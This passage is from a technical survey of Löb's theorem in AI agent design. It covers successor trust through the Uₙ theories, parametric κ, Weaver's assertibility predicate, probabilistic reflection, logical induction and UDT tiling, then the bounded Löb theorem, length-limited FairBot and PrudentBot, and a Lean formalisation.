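If n does not code a ZFC proof of ⊥, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The definition refers to itself, so it needs the diagonal lemma. The argument then runs as follows:

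1. For any particular n, PA can check that n does not code such a proof. So if ZFC is consistent, Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.
2. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a ZFC proof of ⊥. The extra axiom of Uₙ is then empty, so Uₙ is equivalent to PA, Uₙ₋₁ to PA+1, and so on up to U₀, which is equivalent to PA+n. ZFC can carry out this reasoning and knows that PA+n is consistent. It therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, U₀ is consistent.
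3. Now suppose U₀ were inconsistent. ZFC would prove this, and by step 2 it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. So U₀ is consistent. The later theories are as well, because if Uₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Uₙ would prove both that it is consistent and that it is not.
4. Since every Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, the extra axiom of each Uₙ is true. If PA is sound, so is Uₙ.

Consistency gives a limited form of reflection. A Π1 claim is a claim that some search never succeeds. If Uₙ₊₁ proved a false Π1 claim, the search would succeed, PA could verify this, and Uₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. Uₙ can therefore trust Uₙ₊₁ about Π1 claims.

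In a computable world, "the world is never destroyed" is a Π1 claim, so agents with this goal can approve an endless line of successors. "The button gets pressed" is a Σ1 claim, and Uₙ cannot in general infer such a claim from the fact that Uₙ₊₁ proves it. This limit blocks the procrastination paradox, but it also means the construction works for goals of preventing something and not, in general, for goals of bringing something about.

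Fallenstein and Soares show that some goals about utility can be recast in the required form. Suppose an agent compares two infinite sums of discounted utilities, each between 0 and 1. The first sum is at least as large as the second if and only if, for all m and k,

(first m terms of the first sum) + (all the discount factors after m) ≥ (first k terms of the second sum).

If the utilities, the discount factors and the sum of all the discount factors are computable rational numbers, this is a Π1 claim. An agent can then justify indefinitely many rewrites by proving that each is at least as good as its fallback.

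The theories still get weaker, since Uₙ proves the consistency of Uₙ₊₁, which Uₙ₊₁ itself does not prove. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, and conjectures that this holds from the start.

### An unspecified number in place of a fixed theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other proposal, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same theory, which contains a number κ that the theory does not specify. The following version is simpler than theirs. Let P be PA with a new constant κ and, for every formula φ(κ), the axiom

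κ > 0 ∧ □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1).

Here □ stands for provability in P itself, and φ may contain other variables. If P proves something about κ, then it is also true of κ − 1, provided that κ − 1 exists.

If PA is sound, the theorems of P are true whichever natural number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so all the theorems are true too. If all theorems of P are true when κ is n, the new axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and so are all the theorems.

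Now let an agent at step t act only if P proves that the vase then survives from step t to step t + κ. It considers building a successor, which will act at step t + 1:

1. Building the successor does not break the vase at step t. If κ is 0, that is all the agent has to show.
2. If κ > 0, the successor acts only on a proof that the vase survives from step t + 1 to step t + 1 + κ.
3. By the new axiom, this holds with κ − 1 in place of κ, so the vase survives from step t + 1 to step t + κ.

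So the parent approves the successor, which can approve a successor of its own because it has the same theory and rule. From outside the theory, we can set κ to any number, so the vase never breaks.

P proves □φ → φ for an ordinary sentence φ only on the assumption that κ > 0, which P does not prove, so the hypothesis of Löb's theorem is not met. The agent also cannot procrastinate if it has to prove that the button is pressed by step t + κ, because the proof must cover the case κ = 0, where the deadline is now.

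This method gives a weaker guarantee. The agent proves that the vase survives for κ more steps, but cannot even prove that κ is at least 1. Readers of the forum post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* worried that some later agent would discover that κ had reached 0. A reply points out that the agents never discover anything about κ. The post tried to extend the method to infinite values of κ, but its author later said the formalism was wrong.

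A similar trade-off applies to idealised "knowing machines". *Self-referential theories* (2020) recounts that, under certain assumptions, a true theory cannot contain both axioms stating its own truth and a statement of its own code number. Reinhardt conjectured, and Carlson proved, that a theory can contain the truth axioms if it states only that it has *some* code, without specifying which. Löb's proof needs a formula describing the theory's own proofs, and writing that formula requires the code. The restriction would be awkward for an agent that copies its source code into its successor.

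### Weaver's notion of assertibility

The mathematician Nik Weaver, who took part in the same workshop, kept a single theory but changed the condition under which an agent may act. His *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) begins with cases simpler than a successor. Suppose a machine may act once it has proved A, and an assistant that reasons in the same theory reports a proof of A. The machine cannot infer A from □A, so it has to get the assistant's proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows what the result will be.

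Letting the machine also act on a proof of □A would solve this, but some cases would remain. The machine might prove A ∨ □A without proving either half. It might also prove that each A(n) is provable without proving that all of them are true. This second case arises in every consistent theory containing PA. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of ⊥". The theory proves that every A(n) is provable, because if n codes no such proof, a finite check shows this, and if it does, the theory proves everything. If the theory also proved that every A(n) is true, it would prove its own consistency.

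Weaver adds a predicate Wφ for "φ is assertible", meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for φ. His axioms include φ → Wφ and the distribution of W over implication, and they make W(for all n, A(n)) equivalent to "for all n, W(A(n))". They do not include Wφ → φ, and the logic is intuitionistic for sentences that contain W. The extended system proves in a single statement that all its own theorems are assertible (□φ → Wφ), and a rule lets the machine take any action given Wφ that it could take given φ. From "every A(n) is provable" the machine now gets W(every A(n) is true), and from A ∨ □A it gets WA, so it can act in both cases.

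Löb's theorem still holds in the extended system. It also holds for W, because φ → Wφ gives D1 and D3, distribution is D2, and the proof works in intuitionistic logic. Adding Wφ → φ for every φ would therefore make the system inconsistent. Weaver gives up reflection and uses □φ → Wφ instead.

If the original theory is sound, then for any false sentence of arithmetic φ, the extended theory proves none of φ, Wφ, WWφ and so on. Consistency isn't enough to guarantee this, because starting from Θ, which has the axiom □⊥, the extension proves W⊥.

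A successor is harder to trust than an assistant, because the parent has to endorse in advance whatever the successor will decide. Weaver handles this with new constants κ₁, κ₂, …, each larger by one than the next. Agent i may take action b if it proves the statement "b leads to G" with κᵢ copies of W in front. If agent 2 acts on such a proof, agent 1 can put one more W in front of the conclusion. Since κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, this gives agent 1 the number of copies it needs under its own rule.

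A sequence of ordinary natural numbers cannot decrease forever, so the κᵢ have no definite values. If the original theory is consistent, so is every finite part of the system, and hence the whole system. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a more standard solution. He assumes without proof that his soundness results carry over to the system with these constants.

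This scheme doesn't guarantee that the button gets pressed. The rule lets agent 1 activate agent 2 as long as agent 2 will take some licensed action, and activating agent 3 is such an action. If every agent prefers to delegate, each is licensed to do so and nobody presses the button. Unlike in the version with P, no agent has to cover a case where the number has reached 0.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

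Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz tried to escape the obstacle in 2013 by replacing proof with probability. They wanted a function P that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about P, and that knows its own values to any finite precision. For all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

They proved that such a function exists, but the proof gives no way to compute it. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth.

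A sentence L that is equivalent to P(L) < ½ shows how the loophole works. If P(L) were below ½, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to L. If P(L) were above ½, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore 0 to L. Both cases are contradictory, so P(L) is exactly ½. P assigns probability 1 to P(L) lying within any given interval around ½, but not to its lying below ½ or to its lying above ½.

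This imprecision also interferes with Löb's proof. Let M be a sentence equivalent to "P(M) < 1". If P(M) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to that, and hence to M, which is a contradiction. So P(M) = 1, and P must also assign probability 1 to the equivalent sentence "P(M) < 1". M therefore has probability 1 while "M has probability 1" has probability 0, so D1 fails if □φ means P(φ) = 1. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem for sentences such as "This sentence is probably true", the counterpart of Henkin's sentence.

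This system avoids Löb's theorem, but according to Fallenstein and Soares, a 2014 note by Fallenstein shows that it is still subject to the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form as the proof-based systems.

Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the uncomputable function with an algorithm in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them day by day, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits by betting at those probabilities while risking only a bounded loss. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a self-knowledge theorem for it. If today's probability for a sentence lies inside an interval by a small margin, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 to the statement that it lies inside. If it lies outside by that margin, the inductor assigns that statement a probability near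 0. Over time, the margin shrinks to zero and these two probabilities approach 1 and 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a self-trust theorem. If the inductor supposes that on some later day it will assign φ a probability above p, then its present probability for φ, given that supposition, is at least about p. This resembles reflection, with the inductor's future beliefs in place of provable sentences. The theorem does not make every φ probable, because high probability does not satisfy D2, and the inductor's self-knowledge gives it only approximate versions of D1 and D3.

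The theorem holds in the limit and gives no bound on the error on any particular day. It also concerns the inductor's future beliefs and doesn't address a parent's decision about whether to let a successor act.

### Tiling without proofs

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A property tiles if earlier stages of an agent trust later ones. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They also prove tiling results for two versions of updateless decision theory.

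UDT 1.1 starts by choosing a policy that specifies a response to every possible observation. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, a policy that includes self-modification has the same utility as one that behaves the same way without it. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because UDT 1.1 makes every decision in a single calculation and no stage of the agent has to trust another.

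UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which allows coordination to fail. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red. An agent with such problems has a reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1, so the theorem for UDT 1.0 has to assume them away. The proof considers an action that would force one particular later response:

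1. The action is worth as much as pretending to make the change and then giving that response anyway.
2. This is worth at most as much as the best pair of a present action and a later response.
3. The agent expects its own later choice to do as well as the best response, though it doesn't know which response that is.
4. The agent already knows that its later choice will follow UDT 1.0, so some ordinary action is worth at least as much as the self-modification.

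Step 3 is an assumption, which Demski and colleagues call "Faith in Joint Argmax". The argument relies on it where a proof-based agent would rely on reflection. They consider it rather strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem covers only changes to one later response at a time. The agent also needs expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest using the framework of Christiano and colleagues for these, although nobody can compute it.

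Demski and colleagues would like to base a better theorem on logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so commitments based on them are of little value. An updateless agent also has to assign a probability to each of its possible belief states, but a sentence describing a full belief state is far longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability to so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification to address this, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would yield a tiling theorem.

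A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens step 3 by letting the agent misjudge its later choice, as long as the average error goes to zero as it learns. In four places, the original proof requires the agent to know all logical consequences of its beliefs. The follow-up reduces these requirements to one condition on the inductor.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) returns to proofs. It describes an agent that accepts successors it can prove safe, but can't prove that it is safe itself. The failure is easy to reconstruct. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove some dangerous successor safe, and the agent would accept it. The agent's safety therefore implies that PA is consistent, so PA cannot prove that the agent is safe. Payor restores the agent's self-trust with a small change to the acceptance rule.

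### Does this matter for systems that learn?

A neural network does not search a fixed theory for proofs before it acts, so one can object that Löb's theorem is irrelevant to it. Fallenstein and Soares grant that their agents are unrealistic but give two reasons to study them. First, formal logic is poorly suited to predicting the physical world but natural for reasoning about source code, and they expect self-improving systems to use it when those systems need very high confidence in a future version. Second, they expect similar problems to appear in systems that do not use proofs. The button example supports this second reason, since the informal argument for waiting only requires an agent to trust its successor's reasoning, and a version of that argument defeats the probabilistic system.

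This makes the obstacle a useful test case for self-trust, but not evidence that trained models will run into it. Demski and colleagues extend the same question to when people can justifiably trust an AI's decisions and when an AI would leave people free to correct it. They say that tiling theorems are far from yielding practical advice on either.

Two recent papers on self-improvement mention the obstacle but don't try to remove it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) places work on tiling alongside its own results on the limits of computable self-improvement, which rest on Kleene's recursion theorem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the obstacle that a system cannot fully certify its successor, and accepts approximate trust over a bounded period instead. This conclusion is reasonable for a successor with the same theory and an unrestricted goal, but it would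 be too strong as a general rule, because agents that use the theories Uₙ can certify successors indefinitely for goals such as keeping the vase intact.

### What the obstacle depends on

The general obstacle needs three things. T must satisfy D1, D2 and D3 for the formula that describes the successor's proof search, the diagonal lemma must be available for that formula, and the parent's argument must require reflection for the same theory T. The ways round it change different parts of this:

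| Way round | What it changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker and weaker theories | reflection is for another theory | a fixed number of generations |
| The theories Uₙ | reflection is for another theory, and only for Π1 claims | only goals of preventing something, in general |
| An unspecified κ | reflection holds only if κ > 0, and for κ − 1 | the guarantee covers κ steps |
| Weaver's W | □φ implies Wφ instead of φ | an indefinite number of Ws before the goal, and endless delegation |
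| Probabilistic reflection | D1 fails for "has probability 1" | not computable, and subject to procrastination |
| Logical induction | D2 fails, and D1 and D3 hold only approximately | guarantees only in the limit, and only about beliefs |
| UDT 1.0 | no proofs, and trust in later choices is an assumption | strong assumptions about self-knowledge and coordination |

None of these constructions uses Solovay's theorem or the fixed-point theorem of GL. The diagonal lemma is enough to define Uₙ and P, and the existence proof for P(φ) uses a fixed-point theorem from topology. GL with a single box cannot express the sequence Uₙ, because each theory refers to the next. But GL can settle the case of the vase and the button, because the successor uses PA and its choice reduces to one modal equation.

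Solovay's logic S has reflection as an axiom but lacks necessitation, so an agent cannot adopt it as its own theory of provability. A parent agent that wants its successor to rely on the same reasoning needs both reflection and necessitation.

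## Replacing unlimited proof search with a length limit

A real program cannot behave like FairBot, PrudentBot or the agent in the five-and-ten problem, because it would never finish an unsuccessful search through all proofs. A program that has to act needs a rule for when to stop searching, and the simplest is to check only proofs of at most k symbols. The sentence □_kφ means that φ has such a proof. The limit is on symbols rather than lines because a single line can be arbitrarily long.

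The length limit can change the outcome even in easy matches. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, plays against DefectBot, which always defects. CupodBot finds no proof and cooperates when the limit is 10 symbols, but it finds one and defects when the limit is a billion. Most results about limited searches therefore hold only "for all large enough k", where k is the length limit.

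According to the 2014 papers on modal agents, their results should carry over to long enough proof searches. The difficult case is FairBot_k (FairBot with length limit k) playing against a copy of itself. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what would happen, around 95% guessed that both searches would reach the limit without finding a proof and both copies would defect.

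Löb's theorem becomes false if we fix a number k and replace □ with □_k. For any particular k, PA proves □_kφ → φ for every sentence φ, because PA either proves φ in at most k symbols or can prove that no such proof exists by checking the finitely many candidates. So the theorem's hypothesis holds even when φ is 0 = 1. But PA cannot prove the single statement that □_k(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 holds for all k, because that statement expresses PA's consistency. A bounded version of Löb's theorem therefore has to start from one proof that covers every k.

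### What D1, D2 and D3 cost

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016; journal article 2019) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. He works with a proof system S, such as an extension of PA, and tracks how much each use of a derivability condition lengthens a proof. Let e(k) be a bound on the number of symbols S needs to verify a k-symbol proof.

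| | Version with lengths | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, S proves □_kφ | up to e(k) symbols for the new proof |
| D2 | □_a(φ → ψ) → (□_bφ → □_{a+b+c}ψ) | a constant c |
| D3 | □_kφ → □_{e(k)}□_kφ | from k to e(k) |
| Instances | if S proves ∀k φ(k), each φ(k) has a short proof | about log k symbols |

The last row has no counterpart among the original conditions. A general proof has some fixed length, and applying it to a particular k only adds the symbols needed to write k down.

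Critch assumes that S can represent every computable function, can write the number k in about log k symbols, and allows abbreviations. The second assumption is essential because FairBot_k's code contains k, and so does any sentence about FairBot_k. If S wrote k as "0 plus one plus one …", the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates" would be longer than k symbols, no proof of it could fit within the limit, and two copies would always defect. Abbreviations are a convenience that keeps c in the second row independent of the lengths of φ and ψ.

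He estimates that e should be linear for a system designed to make checking easy, but he does not prove any bound on it. Critch and colleagues later assumed linear growth.

### The bounded theorem and FairBot

**Bounded Löb theorem (Critch).** Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than e(c · log k) for every constant c. If S ⊢ ∀k (□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k)), then there is a threshold k̂ such that S ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k).

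The proof follows the original, with a length limit on each box. It uses functions g and h such that g grows faster than log k, h grows faster than e(g), and f grows faster than h. Below, g, h and f stand for their values at k.

| Line | S proves, for all large k | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)) | diagonal lemma with a free variable |
| 2 | □_g ψ(k) → (□_h □_g ψ(k) → □_f p(k)) | D1 and D2, since g + h plus a multiple of log k is below f |
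| 3 | □_g ψ(k) → □_h □_g ψ(k) | D3, since e(g) is below h |
| 4 | □_g ψ(k) → p(k) | 2, 3 and the hypothesis |
| 5 | ψ(k) | 1 and 4 |
| 6 | □_g ψ(k) | D1 from 5, since each instance costs about log k |
| 7 | p(k) | 4 and 6 |

Line 6 relies on line 5 having one proof for all large k. A proof of ψ(k) for a particular k therefore needs only about log k symbols, so it fits within g.

For FairBot, let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and let f(k) = k. S proves □_k p(k) → p(k) from the program's code, with one proof for all k. So S proves p(k) for all large k. The proof for each particular k takes about log k symbols, so both searches find it. As in the unlimited case, the argument does not require S to be sound.

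The growth condition requires k to grow faster than e(c · log k), which it does if e is a polynomial. If verifying a proof took exponentially many symbols, e(c · log k) would be roughly a power of k, and the theorem would not apply to FairBot.

A length limit does not stop the five-and-ten agent from taking 5. Let s(k) be the spurious comparison that 5 is better. If the agent takes 5 whenever it finds a proof of s(k) with at most k symbols, its code implies □_k s(k) → s(k) for all k. It follows that s(k) has a proof of about log k symbols, which is within the limit when k is large, so the agent takes 5.

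Critch extends the cooperation result to agents with different code and different proof-length limits. Any statement about an opponent has to include the opponent's code, so a long program could use up a fixed limit by itself. Critch therefore sets the limit to k + G(ℓ), where k is the agent's parameter, ℓ is the length of the opponent's code, and G is an increasing function. He calls an agent G-fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof within that limit that its opponent cooperates. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate when both values of k are large enough.

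### The system must know that f grows

The theorem needs an assumption missing from its statement. Let p(k) be "no number below k codes a proof of 0 = 1", and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 otherwise. If S is consistent, p(k) is always true, so f(k) is always k and grows fast enough. S also proves the hypothesis, because if p(k) fails, then f(k) = 0, and nothing has a proof of 0 symbols. But the theorem would then imply that S proves that p(k) holds for all large k, which amounts to S proving its own consistency.

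The argument fails at line 2, which requires S to prove that f exceeds g + h plus a multiple of log k. This is true, but S cannot prove it for this definition of f. S can prove it for the ordinary definition, f(k) = k, provided that S can also verify a definite bound on e. As with Kreisel's formulas, what S can prove may differ between two definitions that agree on every number.

This is presumably what Levine means by the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires. In September 2026, he listed it as still to be established for a specific system and coding. He wrote that the next step is to use "the repaired cooperation argument" to compute an explicit threshold above which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. In stating the problem, he didn't say what the repair changed or who made it.

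Critch's 2016 argument for two *different* agents has two small gaps. It applies the rule about instances inside an implication, although he states that rule only for sentences that S has proved outright. It also compares f at two arguments as if f never decreased. Both gaps look easy to fix, and neither affects the argument for two copies of the same program.

Levine also asks exactly how many symbols the shortest proof of φ given by Löb's theorem needs, in terms of k and the length of φ, when □φ → φ has a k-symbol proof. The thirteen-line proof indicates where the length comes from. Most lines add an amount that depends only on φ. The largest addition comes from line 12, where D1 turns a proof of ψ into a proof that this proof exists, which adds about e(k) symbols. So if e is polynomial, the overhead should be too. The constants and the smallest possible overhead are still unknown, and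 without the constants nobody can tell a programmer what k to choose. Levine suggests starting with a weak system and two concrete agents, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

### A fixed system, checked in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues replaced the assumptions about S with a particular system. It extends PA with constants for the actions C and D and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. They measured a proof's length by the number of symbols in its derivation, with numbers written in binary. They verified the results in Lean, building on Saitou and Noguchi's library. Language models wrote most of the code, and Lean's kernel checked every theorem.

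D3 was the hardest part and takes up about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines. Duclaux and colleagues prove it with a polynomial bound of degree 16 instead of the linear bound Critch had estimated. This is enough because the proof of the bounded theorem applies D3 only to very short proofs, of length g, and a power of log k eventually falls below k.

The length limit k may have to be very large before the theorem applies. Suppose g(k) is (log₂ k)² and ignore all constants. If e(x) = x, then e(g(k)) < k holds from k = 17 on. If e(x) = x¹⁶, it holds permanently only once k exceeds 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ symbols. The sixteenth power is an upper bound and the actual growth may be much slower, but the theorem as it stands doesn't guarantee cooperation at limits a computer could handle. The Lean proof doesn't compute a threshold either, because it uses Gödel's completeness theorem to show that some of the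 proofs exist, and that theorem gives no information about their length.

The argument that FairBot_k defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates relies on swapping C and D. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this outcome, but they pointed out that the swap does not mirror the proof checker inside each program. If C were 0 and D were 1, swapping the letters in a proof could turn an axiom into a falsehood. Duclaux and colleagues leave open which action is 0, so in their system the swap always turns axioms into axioms. They also refer to each program by a term built from the two action constants, because the swap turns that term into one for the mirrored program, whereas it would leave an ordinary numeral for the program's code unchanged.

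The result holds for every k. It agrees with the table for unlimited searches, where the row for "FairBot cooperates" is true, false, false and the row for "CupodBot cooperates" is false, true, true. But the proof covers only systems with this symmetry. Without the symmetry, one would have to reason about what each program can prove about the other's unsuccessful search, which is why Critch and colleagues considered the problem hard.

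Duclaux and colleagues also use the bounded theorem to show that when FairBot_k plays DIMCID, the agent from the example that they refuted, both defect. DIMCID defects against any given opponent once k is large enough, so the claim that it cooperates is false and FairBot_k finds no proof of it.

### Why it is expensive to prove that a search fails

PA cannot prove of any sentence that it has no proof at all. But if a sentence has no proof of at most k symbols, PA can always prove that, because there are only finitely many candidates to check. A program with limit k can use this result only if the proof of it also fits within k symbols.

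A provable statement may have no proof within the length limit. Duclaux and colleagues describe AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Let a be the statement "AntiBot defects against itself", so that a is equivalent to ¬□_k a. If a had a proof within the limit, AntiBot would cooperate and a would be false. Since the proof system is sound, no such proof exists, so AntiBot defects and a is true. The statement a is a bounded version of Gödel's sentence G. Unlike G, it is provable, but only in more than k symbols.

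For other failed searches, the length of a proof that the search fails depends on consistency. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. A proof of a contradiction with slightly fewer than k symbols could be extended to a k-symbol proof of anything. So a proof that a search with limit k fails can be turned into a proof of Con(n), for an n just below k, by adding a few lines. The proof of failure can therefore be at most a few lines shorter than the shortest proof of Con(n).

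- **At least n^ε symbols**, for some ε > 0. Duclaux and colleagues credit this bound to unpublished work by Harvey Friedman from 1979 and to Pavel Pudlák's paper of 1986.
- **At most polynomially many.** Checking every candidate would take exponentially many symbols, but Pudlák found a shorter way. PA can define truth for formulas of up to n symbols, and use the definition to show that every line of an n-symbol proof is true.

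These bounds leave open whether about n symbols are enough, which is the question that matters for a program. Duclaux and colleagues know of no answer. They decide 69 of the 78 pairings among their twelve main programs and show that the other nine depend on this question.

One of the nine is FairBot_k against a program that defects only if it proves that its opponent is CupodBot, symbol for symbol. Against FairBot that search fails, so the program cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove, within k symbols, that the other program's search fails. If the searches are unlimited and use PA, FairBot certainly defects, because PA cannot prove that any such search fails. A limited FairBot might cooperate, so results about unlimited searches do not automatically apply to limited ones.

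The outcome of CupodBot against CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, depends on two such questions. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both cooperate. If CIMCIC finds no proof but CupodBot proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither finds a proof, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

Trust in successors changes in a similar way. By Pudlák's method, PA can prove reflection for all proofs of at most k symbols, so a parent whose limit is a suitable power of k can approve a successor with limit k. If both limits are k, AntiBot's sentence a is an obstacle. The implication □_k a → a is equivalent to a, so the parent cannot prove it in appreciably fewer than k symbols. Each generation therefore needs a lower limit than the last, much as each needs a weaker theory when proof search is unlimited.

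### PrudentBot with a limit

PrudentBot cooperates only if it also proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot must therefore prove that FairBot's search fails, and such proofs are long. Critch and colleagues left open whether a bounded PrudentBot exists.

Duclaux and colleagues define a length-limited PrudentBot that runs both searches in the same system with the same limit. It defects against CooperateBot, as it should. Its matches against FairBot, CIMCIC and itself are undecided. If the relevant search can be proved to fail within the limit, both sides cooperate in all three matches. Otherwise both sides defect, as they do with the unlimited PrudentBot when its second search uses PA instead of PA+1.

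They remark that with limited searches there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger limit. That is true of their library, where all programs share one system, but a designer can still run the second search in PA+1 with a length limit:

1. As in the unlimited case, PA+1 proves that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot. One proof covers all k, so each instance takes about log k symbols.
2. PA can verify that PrudentBot's second search finds this proof. What remains of PrudentBot's definition is that it cooperates if it finds a PA proof that FairBot_k does.
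3. The bounded Löb theorem now applies to "both cooperate", as it does for two FairBots, and both cooperate for large k.

The same reasoning works for two PrudentBots. Against CooperateBot, the second search is for a proof of a false statement, so it fails if PA+1 is sound. Using PA+1 instead of PA helps even more here than in the unlimited case, because it replaces a proof of uncertain length with a very short one.

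### Theories with bounded quantifiers

Another way to model limited reasoning is to use *bounded arithmetic*, a weak theory in which proofs can have any length. It allows induction only for formulas in which every quantifier ranges over numbers below some given bound.

The theory IΔ₀+EXP includes an axiom that 2ˣ exists for every x. De Jongh, Jumelet and Montagna (1991) showed in *On the proof of Solovay's theorem* that this theory is strong enough to carry out Solovay's proof. The harder case is IΔ₀+Ω₁, which replaces exponentiation with a slower-growing function and is closer to reasoning in polynomial time. It can still code formulas and proofs, and Saitou and Noguchi note that these constructions work over similarly weak theories. D1, D2 and D3 hold, so GL remains sound.

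Solovay's proof that GL is complete may not carry over to IΔ₀+Ω₁, because it needs σ → □σ for Σ1 sentences that D3 does not cover. Rineke Verbrugge showed that if IΔ₀+Ω₁ proved this principle for formulas about which of two proofs comes first, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers do not believe. In 1993 Alessandro Berarducci and Verbrugge proved that the theory's provability logic contains GL and ruled out some ways it could be larger, but they left open whether it is exactly GL.

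For an agent that searches in such a theory, a derivation in GL is as reliable as before. Only the inference from "GL does not prove it" to "some realization is unprovable" is no longer supported. None of these results takes proof length into account. Critch and colleagues ask for a version of GL that does, with a length attached to every box. The bounded Löb theorem would be one rule of such a logic, but the logic would also need other rules to handle matches that depend on failed searches.

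### Agents that run their opponents

Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, from a 2019 paper, uses no proofs. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately, and otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the resulting action. When two copies play each other, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain stops after 1/ε levels on average. The last level cooperates and every level above copies it, so both programs cooperate with certainty. This argument doesn't use Löb's theorem or require a proof-length limit above some unknown threshold.

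In return, the program gives up full protection from exploitation, since it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. With the payoffs used here, DefectBot earns 1 + 2ε on average, and switching to it brings no gain as long as ε is at most ½.

Oesterheld examined how this program fares against agents that search for proofs, without length limits:

| Opponent | Outcome | Why |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | both cooperate | Löb's theorem |
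| CIMCIC | both cooperate | the simulator copies CIMCIC, so the implication CIMCIC looks for follows from its code |
| PrudentBot, requiring defection against DefectBot with probability at least θ | both cooperate if θ ≤ 1 − ε | the simulator defects against DefectBot with probability exactly 1 − ε |

The original PrudentBot demands certain defection, which means θ = 1, so it defects against the simulator. The simulator then cooperates only with probability ε. (Oesterheld's proposition, as printed, counts θ = 1 − ε as a failure, but his proof and his main theorem put it on the cooperating side.)

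The result in the first row still holds under a length limit. The two programs' code satisfies the hypothesis of the bounded theorem, so they cooperate for large k. But the simulator usually has to run FairBot_k's entire search, so it saves no time against such an opponent.

Proof-based agents can also cooperate when their choices are random. Critch and colleagues describe a FairBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. When the length limit k is large, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent.

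Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computation than proof search. Going through all strings of up to k symbols takes time exponential in k. Critch and colleagues reply that a program need not try the strings in a fixed order. FairBot's action depends only on whether a proof exists within the limit, so it can try the proof from the bounded Löb theorem first and stop almost at once. This helps when a short proof exists and the designer knows roughly what it looks like. Against DefectBot there is no proof to find, so FairBot_k still has to search all the way to its limit unless it has a quicker way to establish that the search will fail.

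Levine reports that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have since characterised the equilibria that simulation-based programs can reach, and that supporters of the approach consider it more robust than cooperation through Löb's theorem. When both programs simulate, a checker needs only a short probability calculation, but if either searches for proofs, the checker again needs the bounded theorem, its assumptions about the proof system and a large enough k.
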